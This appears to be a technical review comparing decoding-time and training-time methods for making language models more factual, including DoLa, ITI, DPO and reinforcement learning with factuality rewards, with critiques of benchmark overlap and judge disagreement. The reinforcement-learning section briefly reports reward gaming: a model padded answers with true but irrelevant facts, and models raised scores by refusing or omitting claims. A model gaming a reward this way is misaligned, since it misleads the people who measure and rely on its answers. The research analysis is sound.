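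new probability of v ∝ exp(−λ E(v)) × old probability of v

The strength λ and the layer both need tuning. For a 32-layer model, Chen, Xiong and colleagues give four layers and three strengths as example values, which makes 12 combinations. In their main comparison, they tuned both separately on each benchmark, using the same two-halves procedure. They also tuned on TruthfulQA alone and used those settings on every benchmark, and the method still beat greedy decoding on trivia questions.

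With tuning on TruthfulQA itself, True\*Info rose from 55.8% to 59.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and from 47.1% to 55.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's truth score fell by 3 points, and its refusals dropped from 30% to 16%. On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 0.9 to 2 points.

Induce-then-contrast decoding does involve training, but on false answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, fine-tuned a copy of the model to hallucinate and then subtracted its predictions from the original's:

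score(x) = β log p(x, original model) − log p(x, hallucinating copy)

A cut-off like DoLa's removes implausible tokens, and β sets the balance between the two models. If the original model gives "Olympia" and "Seattle" similar probabilities but the copy gives "Seattle" a much higher one, the subtraction leaves "Olympia" with the higher score.

The training data resembled the test data in form. Zhang, Cui and colleagues used 10,000 false answers to questions for TruthfulQA, taken from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinations written by ChatGPT. They used 3,500 false biographies for a test on biographies. The Llama-2 7B chat model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA rose from 37.6% to 46.3%, and the biographies' FActScore rose from 63.8 to 66.3. False summaries and dialogues also improved results on TruthfulQA, but by less. MC2 reached 69.1% with question-and-answer data, 64.8% with dialogues and 63.7%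 with summaries.

By the four levels of similarity, this is in-domain training without overlapping items, although the paper presents it as a decoding method. A later test suggests that much of its effect is specific to TruthfulQA. When Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Lower Layers Matter*, MC1 on TruthfulQA rose by 18.6 points, from 43.1% to 61.8%, but scores on the three parts of FACTOR rose by only 1.4 to 1.7 points. A copy of the model trained on invented answers may have learned how such answers sound, which would help most on a test where many of the options are invented.

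### Sun's six controls

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, June 2026) tested whether such methods still help models with much higher baseline scores. The original LLaMA-7B answered about a quarter of TruthfulQA questions both truthfully and informatively. Under a different judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 61% with greedy decoding and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76%.

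Sun used six controls:

- Trained methods learn from 512 HaluEval questions that do not overlap with TruthfulQA.
- Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, act as judges, with three versions of the judging prompt.
- Every method competes with two simple settings: temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens.
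- Separate comparisons cover answers of similar length and answers that are not refusals.
- Bootstrap intervals show how much a score would vary with a different draw of questions.
- Three runs with different random seeds show the remaining noise, about 1.3 points either way.

The study tests 15 methods on TruthfulQA, HaluEval's questions and TriviaQA. They include DoLa, ITI, contrastive decoding with a second, weaker model, three kinds of trained add-on, and several ways of making the model reason before it answers. Four of the five models are instruction-tuned. All five date from 2024 and have 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the strongest current systems.

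The first comparison used 100 TruthfulQA questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61% |
| DoLa, best setting | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% |
| ITI, best setting | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| TRACE-LD, a trained adapter | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 59% | 57% | 49% |
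| Self-critique | 75% | 83% | 71% |

In a separate sweep, all seven settings of DoLa scored between 58% and 60%, against about 61% for greedy decoding. These seven losses are much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the runs share a baseline and probably their questions. The differences are also tiny, since one point on 100 questions is a single answer.

Contrastive decoding can raise a model's truth score while making its answers worse overall. As Sun increased the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Chuang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2023, when contrasting LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B made the larger model decline to answer 63% of the questions. Yet the 66% at Sun's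 weakest setting is higher than the scores for greedy decoding and for temperature 0.3, which reached 61%. This contradicts Sun's conclusion that no such method beat the simple temperature setting, although the difference may be noise.

### The adapter that went from +7.5 to −2.0

Sun's main result is about TRACE-LD, an adapter with 2.3 million parameters that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens. It appeared to gain 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with 27.2% of TruthfulQA, but it lost 2.0 points when Sun trained it on HaluEval and tested it on all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

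That 9.5-point swing combines two changes. Training on HaluEval reduced the gain to 1.0 on the first 100 questions, and testing on the full benchmark turned it into a loss. The 95% interval for the loss runs from −4.9 to +1.1, so the adapter may have had no effect.

Memorised answers could explain the first figure. If the whole gain came from the overlapping 27.2%, the model's score on those questions would have to rise by about 28 points, from roughly 61% to 89%. That would be unsurprising for questions it had trained on. But Sun also varied the amount of overlap directly, and the results point the other way:

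| Training data | Overlap with the test | Change from greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, 512 examples | 0% | +1.5 |
| In-domain, 100 examples | 0% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 40 examples | 5% | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, 220 examples | 27% | −1.5 |

The adapter gains 7.5 points in one experiment and loses 1.5 in another with about the same overlap. Sun takes the falling scores as a sign of contamination, but memorised test answers should raise a score. The two experiments may have used different settings, judges or questions, and Sun does not reconcile them. Scoring the overlapping questions separately would have tested the contamination explanation directly.

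The differences in the table are also too small to establish a trend. The adapter and greedy decoding received different verdicts on 160 of the full benchmark's 817 questions. At that rate of disagreement, a test of 817 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, a test of 200 about 9 points and a test of 100 about 12 points. Sun gives the limit as 4.8 points for both 817 and 200 questions, but that figure can be about right only for 817. The scores in the overlap experiment are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions.

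The study therefore doesn't show that contamination inflates gains sixfold, as Sun claims, or that in-domain training is useless. The adapter lost 5.8 points on HaluEval questions after training on HaluEval, which suggests that it was a poor way of learning from examples. Sun also trained 43 versions with different settings, and their TruthfulQA scores all fell within 4 points of one another. The adapter changed 15% of the tokens, and more than half of those were function words, so most of its changes did not target facts.

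### Judges that disagree

The same answers by TRACE-LD and greedy decoding received very different scores depending on the judge:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed scoring guide | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

Changing the judge's instructions moved the greedy score by 24 points, much more than any decoding method did. Changing the judge model was even more worrying, because it altered the comparison itself. With 100 questions, a difference of 1 or 3 points could be chance, but the 21-point loss is too large for that. Sun gives no human ratings that could settle which judge was right.

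The judges' disagreement is the study's most useful finding for interpreting other papers, but it also makes Sun's rankings less certain. Sun reports it only for TRACE-LD, but a different judge might also have ranked DoLa, ITI or self-critique differently.

### Thinking before answering

The largest gains came from prompts that make the model reason first. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model works through the question before it answers. In self-critique, it drafts an answer, looks for errors and rewrites it. The table shows the change in points from greedy decoding.

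| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |

The gains on HaluEval and TriviaQA are harder to dismiss than those on TruthfulQA because several are large and chain of thought helped both models. They also fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts they have encoded.

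The 12-point gain on TruthfulQA needs more caution. Sun measured it on 200 questions, where self-critique gained 12.5 points, or 25 answers. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, self-critique also gained a net 25 answers, improving 68 and worsening 43. The 817 include the 200, so if the procedure was the same both times, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. In that case, the smaller sample happened to favor self-critique, and it may have favored chain of thought too.

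Sun tested whether longer answers explain the chain-of-thought gain by asking for brief reasoning and an answer of one or two sentences. This version scored 75% with an average of 245 characters, compared with 61% and 554 characters for greedy decoding. The result rules out longer answers as the cause, but brevity could still explain the higher score, because a short answer makes fewer claims that a judge could mark as false. The test lacks a comparison with a prompt that asks for short answers without reasoning.

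### The seven-point checklist

Sun turns the controls into a checklist for later studies. The right-hand column shows how far Sun's own study follows it.

| Requirement | In Sun's study |
|---|---|
| Report the overlap between training and test data | Yes, for the adapter |
| Use judges from more than one model family | For the adapter and greedy decoding |
| Try at least two judge prompts on the same answers | For the adapter and greedy decoding |
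| Beat simple temperature and top-p settings | Yes, mostly on 100 questions |
| Report length-matched and non-refusal answers separately | For the adapter |
| Give paired bootstrap intervals | For temperature 0.3, the adapter and self-critique |
| Repeat with at least three random seeds | A general noise level of 1.3 points |

The requirements are sensible and mostly easy to meet. But the full set of checks covers TRACE-LD, an adapter few other people use, while DoLa was not tested on the complete benchmark. Sun also wrote new versions of DoLa and ITI because DoLa's original code does not work with Llama 3, so a bug or a poor setting could explain a small loss.

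### Other tests on instruction-tuned models

Four other groups have compared DoLa with greedy decoding on instruction-tuned models while proposing their own methods. They had no particular reason to make DoLa look good, so their results could be biased against it. In *PruneCD*, one of these groups (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the Hugging Face software library's version of DoLa, which supports Llama 3.

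| Test by | Model | MC1 | True\*Info | Another factual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.6 → 33.0% | – | FActScore: 63.8 → 61.3 |
| Chen, Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 33.5 → 33.7% | 55.8 → 58.5% | TriviaQA: 44.4 → 45.2% |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1 → 43.0% | – | FACTOR, Wikipedia: 59.2 → 59.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 → 38.7% | 37.3 → 52.6% | TriviaQA: 67.0 → 67.3% |

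Apart from one cell, the table supports Sun's doubts about DoLa. The third row is especially relevant because it covers the same model with separately written code. The first two rows also show that the implementation matters a lot, since DoLa lowers the same model's MC1 by 4.6 points in one row and raises it by 0.2 in the other.

The exception is the 15-point gain in True\*Info on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is as large as the gains reported in 2023. The score rose because the model answered more often. Informative answers rose from 42% to 66%, while true ones fell from 89% to 79%, so the share of false answers nearly doubled. If every uninformative answer was counted as true, the accuracy of the informative ones fell from about 73% to 69%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The gain is not evidence of better recall, and the flat TriviaQA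 score suggests that recall did not improve.

Yu and colleagues also found a possible reason why DoLa does so little here. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it always chose the earliest layer available, which was layer 16 or layer 0 depending on the range. With the later range, the draft predictions on 1,000 TriviaQA questions were almost uniform. Their average entropy was 11.75, and the maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76. Subtracting nearly the same number from every candidate's score hardly changes their order, so the model chooses much as it would with greedy decoding.

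The repetition penalty of 1.2, which Yu and colleagues took from the original DoLa paper, may explain the sharp drop in refusals. The Hugging Face software normally applies this penalty to tokens in the prompt as well, and their prompt contained the phrase "I have no comment". If greedy decoding ran without the penalty, the penalty alone could have made refusals rarer. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the contrast between layers.

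DoLa's multiple-choice gains have held up on base models. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, tested it on ten models without instruction tuning, and MC1 rose on all ten by 1.6 to 9.3 points. They still used TruthfulQA to choose the range of layers, and the gains did not always extend to other tests. On FACTOR's news passages, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 46.5%.

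In their tests, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B improved its MC1 score from 31.6% to 35.6%. Yu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version, whose score moved from 38.6% to 38.7%. These results fit Sun's suggestion that instruction tuning already captures most of what changing output probabilities can achieve. However, they come from two laboratories using different code, and Sun's tables have no DoLa score for a base model that could confirm the explanation.

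## Biographies and medical answers: preference tuning against decoding

A biography can include almost any fact about a person, so its accuracy depends partly on which facts the model includes. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used preference tuning to make 7-billion-parameter Llama models more accurate in biographies and medical answers, and compared the results with DoLa and ITI. In biographies of people outside the training set, 89.5% of the tuned Llama-2's claims were correct, compared with 69.6% with DoLa. Few other experiments show in-domain training outperforming a general decoding method by such a wide margin.

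### Preference pairs without human labels

For each training prompt, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft, Llama-1-7B generates several answers. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, and an automatic scorer estimates the share that are true. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield 13,320 pairs, minus any ties.

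Tian and colleagues tried two scorers. One is FActScore, in which a small fact-checking model compares each claim with Wikipedia. The other uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. If a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951 and 14 of the 20 answers are 1955, the claim scores 0.7 even though most of the answers contradict it. Because this scorer measures how consistently the model answers each question, it gives higher scores to biographies that stick to subjects on which the model is consistent.

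The researchers then fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, which teaches it the form of the task. DPO starts from this SFT model and lowers the following loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(a | x) ÷ π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) ÷ π₀(b | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the SFT model, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one does. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 0.5. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

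The formula uses only the order of the two answers. A biography with 12 correct claims out of 12 gets the same label whether the other biography has 11 correct or 3. The label also doesn't show which claims are false, so the model learns whatever tends to distinguish the better answers across thousands of pairs. That could be accuracy, a plainer style or a safer choice of facts.

### Results on new people and illnesses

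The biography test covered 59 well-known people who were not among the 296 used in training. For the medical test, Tian and colleagues trained on 150 conditions and tested on 50 others, with questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" FActScore counted the correct and false claims, and a medical claim also had to be relevant to count as correct. The published version of the paper, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), reports new results from larger tests of 125 people and 100 conditions. The table shows the share of correct claims in both versions.

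| Llama-2-7B | Biographies, 2023 | Biographies, 2024 | Medical, 2023 | Medical, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| SFT and DoLa | 69.6% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| SFT and ITI | 76.0% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Meta's chat model | 74.8% | 77.4% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| DPO, scored by consistency | 84.6% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| DPO, scored by Wikipedia | 89.5% | 88.0% | 78.3% | 80.9% |

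The model tuned on Wikipedia-scored pairs scores highest in every column. DoLa's only gain over the SFT model, 5.5 points on medical answers, disappeared in the larger test. The results for Llama-1 were less stable. Its SFT model scored 56.8% on biographies in 2023 and 69.6% in 2024, so the apparent gain from preference tuning fell from 24 points to 12.

The 2023 abstract advertises a 58% reduction in the biography error rate compared with the chat model. That figure follows from the average number of claims per biography:

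| Llama-2-7B, biographies, 2023 | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 |
| SFT and DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 |
| SFT and ITI | 18.50 | 5.75 |
| Meta's chat model | 19.03 | 6.41 |
| DPO, scored by consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 |
| DPO, scored by Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 |

The chat model made an average of 6.41 false claims out of 25.44 per biography, an error rate of 25.2%. The tuned model made 2.00 out of 19.06, or 10.5%. Tuning therefore cut the error rate by 58%, or about 15 percentage points, but the tuned model also made about two fewer correct claims per biography.

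The 2024 abstract reports a 53% reduction in the error rate, but its table shows a drop from 22.6% to 12.0%, a 47% reduction. The new rate is 53% of the old one, so the abstract probably gives the share of errors that remained instead of the share that tuning removed.

### What the gain consists of

The training pairs covered different people and illnesses from the test, so memorised answers about the test subjects can't explain the result. But the training and test prompts had the same form, the people in both sets were famous, and FActScore was used both to choose the preferred answers and to score the test. Of the four levels of similarity set out earlier, this is the same dataset with new items.

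Part of the gain probably comes from choosing safer facts. The consistency scorer doesn't check claims against an outside source, yet tuning with it raised Llama-2's biography score by 14.5 points in 2023. Each biography had three fewer false claims and about one fewer correct claim, as would be expected if the model had learned to skip uncertain subjects.

After DPO, the Wikipedia-scored model gave 17.06 correct claims per biography, up from 12.19, and false claims fell from 5.19 to 2.00. Omitting claims or stopping sooner could not explain the rise in correct ones. The extra claims may still be easy ones, such as a person's nationality, since FActScore counts every claim equally. Tian and colleagues don't break the claims down by type, so it's unclear whether the model recalled more or only learned which facts are safe to state.

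The model might also have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. To check this, Tian and colleagues hired people to count the facts and errors in the Llama-1 models' answers, using the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Llama-1-7B answers | SFT only | DPO, scored by Wikipedia | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human count | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
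| Medical, human count | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

The human raters confirmed the whole gain for biographies but found a smaller, though still substantial, gain for medical answers, where FActScore overstated it by about half. The raters did not assess DoLa or ITI, so their ratings support the gain from tuning but not the exact difference between the methods.

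Tuning also changed the style. Tian and colleagues describe the new answers as more direct, with simpler sentences and less storytelling, and in one example the biography lists accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-scored model less conversational than the SFT model in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 found the Wikipedia-scored model's answers more fluent than the SFT model's in only 33% of 100 comparisons, compared with 75% for the consistency-scored model and 16% for DoLa, so tuning is not the only method that can reduce fluency. The plainer style could also affect the accuracy score, because short declarative sentences are easier to split into claims and check.

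#### In-domain labels for ITI

Tian and colleagues found ITI's directions from correct and incorrect claims in the training answers, as labelled by FActScore, so ITI was not a general method in this experiment. DPO also learned from in-domain labels, and only DoLa used none. Yet on Llama-2's biographies, ITI improved on the SFT model by 6 points in 2023 and 2.5 in 2024, while DPO improved on it by 19 points both times, so in-domain labels alone don't guarantee a large gain. ITI's fixed shift may be too crude for an answer that makes 20 different claims, whereas DPO can adjust the whole model.

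#### A smaller lead on the chat model

Tuning's lead over DoLa is 3 to 4 points, instead of 18 to 20, when both methods start from Llama-2-Chat, which had already gone through RLHF. In the 2024 biography test, the chat model scored 77.4% unaided, 79.3% with DoLa and 82.1% after tuning on pairs scored against Wikipedia. For medical answers, the figures were 61.9%, 62.4% and 66.7%.

The SFT model was trained on Llama-1's answers, including the mistakes, so it may have had more errors for DPO to correct. The chat model's answers also differed from the Llama-1 answers in the preference pairs, which may have made those pairs less useful for training it. Whatever the cause, the 20-point lead doesn't show how much a developer would gain from tuning a finished chatbot.

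### Adding DoLa to a tuned model

A developer can combine the two approaches by using DoLa to decode from a tuned model. Tian and colleagues tried this with the models trained on preference pairs scored against Wikipedia.

| Tuned model, without → with DoLa | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 81.2 → 86.4% | 81.2 → 83.1% |
| Llama-1, medical | 70.7 → 76.7% | 74.6 → 78.5% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 89.5 → 86.5% | 88.0 → 87.3% |
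| Llama-2, medical | 78.3 → 79.4% | 80.9 → 83.0% |

DoLa helped in three of the four cases in both versions, with Llama-2's biographies the exception each time. The average gain was about 2 points. Tian and colleagues suggest that the two methods work through complementary mechanisms, which would fit this pattern. But a 2-point difference is hard to distinguish from chance in tests of this size, especially since claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so 100 answers with 16 claims each provide much less information than 1,600 separate questions.

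### Factuality-aware DPO

DPO can also make a model less accurate, because people and automatic judges sometimes prefer a confident false answer to a dull true one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in Skywork, a general collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model wrote false variants of correct answers to add contrast. The researchers swapped the two answers in a pair when the preferred one was false and the rejected one was factual. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

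They also changed the loss for pairs with one factual and one false answer. If m is the difference between the two log ratios in ordinary DPO, the new loss is

loss = −log σ( β (m − λ) )

For all other pairs λ drops out, which leaves ordinary DPO. The main experiments set λ to 100, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart for much longer. If β is 0.1, for example, ordinary DPO pushes with less than 1% of its maximum force by the time m reaches 50, while the new loss still pushes with 99%. On Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO left 8.0% of answers hallucinated. Swapping labels alone reduced this to 3.6%, λ alone to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%.

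Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10. On Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 30.2%. The rate also fell on five other models but rose from 9.8% to 11.6% on Gemma-2-2B, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all models.

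This main test is in-domain, since its questions came from a held-out part of the same collection. The model that labelled the training data also marked the answers. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8), but a tuned model could still score higher by giving answers that the marking model overrates.

On TruthfulQA, an out-of-domain test, Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 score rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with the new method and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on factual answers lowered it to 39.3%. Li and colleagues also found a loss, though a small one, when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. These scores should be treated with some caution. MC3, which should measure something different, is identical to MC1 in all seven rows of the same table, so the scoring code may have had a fault.

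### Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may come from an older or weaker model. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers throughout training and a reward function scores them. Most of the recent work on factuality uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

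#### Precision, detail and relevance

A reward based on precision alone is easy to exploit. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of true facts about immigration law. They settled on a reward with three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

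F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, both counted by VeriScore, an automatic checker that uses web search. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Adding one to T discourages very short answers. An answer with only one claim scores 0.5 on the first term if that claim is supported, while an answer with 27 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.87.

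A model wrote the roughly 7,000 synthetic training questions after being given questions from LongFact, one of the six test sets, and real user requests. Reinforcement learning raised the average precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o might have preferred the DPO model's answers more often if relevance had also been considered in constructing the training pairs.

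The gains extended to questions unlike those in training. The error rate fell by 29% on biographies and by 49% on both LongFact and AlpacaFact, a set of user instructions that the training prompts were not modeled on. All six tests used VeriScore, though with different underlying models from those used in training.

#### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one error therefore gets the same reward as an answer with twenty. Newer papers, such as *Only Say What You Know* (2026), use this reward and the VeriScore reward as baselines.

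The training prompts were real user requests with factual content, so biographies were largely out of domain. On Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 51.7% for a VeriScore reward. The number of claims per biography dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model had learned to leave out were mostly false.

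On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, training also made the model better at judging when to answer, with no sign that it could recall more. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the trained model declined 55% of the questions. The share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 71% to 27%, and the share it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after.

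The model's average score on ten general tests stayed about the same, at 62.2% against 61.6%. But the researchers stopped training whenever a score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, so the tests were not a fully independent check.

#### Setting the balance between precision and coverage

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* how much the result depends on what the reward measures. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the base model and made a checklist of the claims in them that Wikipedia supported. The reward combined coverage of this checklist with a small model's estimate of whether each claim in the new answer was true.

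With Qwen2.5-14B, rewarding only the checklist gave a FActScore of 48.8% on biographies, barely above the 46.8% before training. Rewarding only estimated truth gave 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki, a separate test of long answers, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. The chosen mixture of the two rewards scored 61.2% on biographies and kept recall at 68.1%. A developer could move the biography score by about 21 points by changing the weights. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a related approach, in which each question has its own list of information that a good answer should cover.

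#### Biography scores across the studies

The next table lists the biography results. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different people, checkers and sources of evidence. The figures from Li, Wang and colleagues come from runs that started with a fine-tuned reasoning model and used FActScore as the reward.

| Study | Model | Training prompts | Before | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
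|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | Biographies | 68.7% | 88.0% | – |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic factual questions | 25.9% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Real user requests | 23.8% | 33.1% | 54.2% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Long factual questions | 48.7% | 53.0% | 57.6% |

DPO cut the error rate by 62% when the training prompts were biographies, and by 8 to 28% when they were other questions. This suggests that matching the training to the test matters a great deal, but the test in the first row was also easier because it covered only well-known people. A model can probably produce more correct facts about them, whereas an answer about an obscure person may have little left once the false claims are removed. Training copies of the same model separately on each kind of prompt and testing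 them on the same biographies would separate the two explanations.

### The October 2026 reproduction

Most of these gains were reported by the groups that proposed the methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt five such methods, including that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and found that none of the resulting models did substantially better than the original on the same tests.

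On biographies, the untrained model's precision was 35.1%. Four of the five methods scored lower, between 28.1% and 34.3%. The fifth, FAITH, scored 37.4%, but its answers were about three words long and contained 0.4 correct claims on average. The released model of another method, KnowRL, raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7% because it refused more often and the measure excludes refusals. It declined 93% of the 500 questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

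This is a strong reason to be cautious about published gains, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work. Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters instead of whole models and ran each method once. For the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, they could run only about a tenth of the original training steps. They did not test the method of Tian and colleagues, and none of the five methods they did test trains specifically on biographies.

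The reproduction raises a doubt about automatic checkers that extends beyond this study. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained using such a checker loses reward for true claims that a search fails to confirm, so it may learn to prefer facts that are easy to look up. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

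## Biography-tuned models tested on other kinds of question

Tuning a model on biographies makes its biographies more accurate. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, measured how this training affects other kinds of answer. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several biographies of each of a number of well-known people, then used FActScore to determine which biography was more accurate in each of about 2,700 pairs per model. They trained each model on its own pairs with DPO and, in separate runs, with four related algorithms that use other loss functions (IPO, KTO, CPO and RSO).

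The ten tuned models then took four tests, of which only the first is in-domain.

| Test | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44 | A short biography of the actor Robert Duvall |
| Open explanations (FAVA) | 100 | An explanation of Hypermarcas, with its industry and key person |
| False premises (FPQA) | 986 | Why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize) |
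| Short facts (KUQA) | 946 | The languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child |

The next table shows the average change in points over the five algorithms, with the range in brackets.

| Test | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +4.4 (+0.8 to +7.0) | +2.0 (−3.6 to +5.6) |
| Open explanations | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.9) | +1.3 (−1.0 to +3.2) |
| False premises | +14.5 (+11.5 to +21.0) | −19.9 (−35.7 to +2.9) |
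| Short facts | −3.4 (−7.2 to −0.7) | −6.6 (−18.1 to −0.3) |

DPO alone raised the biography scores by 5.2 and 5.6 points. Tian and colleagues got similar gains in 2024 when they tuned the same Llama-2 chat model on biographies. But the test covered only 44 people. If individual biographies typically score 10 points above or below the average, each model's average has a standard error of 1.5 points.

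Yuan and colleagues conclude that scores outside biographies rise minimally or fall, by up to 8.47%, but that figure is the drop in the average of all four tests, including biographies, for Llama-3 tuned with RSO. On false premises alone, the same model's score fell from 82.9% to 47.3%. The conclusion also doesn't fit Llama-2, which gained at least 11 points on false premises with every algorithm. The loss on short facts is smaller but appears in all ten runs. An unfamiliar subject can't fully explain that loss, because the question about Mila Kunis concerns the kind of person the models had trained on.

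### Too little change or the wrong change

Yuan and colleagues propose two explanations for the poor results. The first, which they call under-alignment, is that training barely changes how the model answers other kinds of question. The second, over-alignment, is that the model learns a pattern from the training biographies that is unrelated to accuracy, such as vague praise, and carries it over to questions where it does harm. The remedy for under-alignment is a stronger signal about facts, while over-alignment requires training pairs without the misleading pattern.

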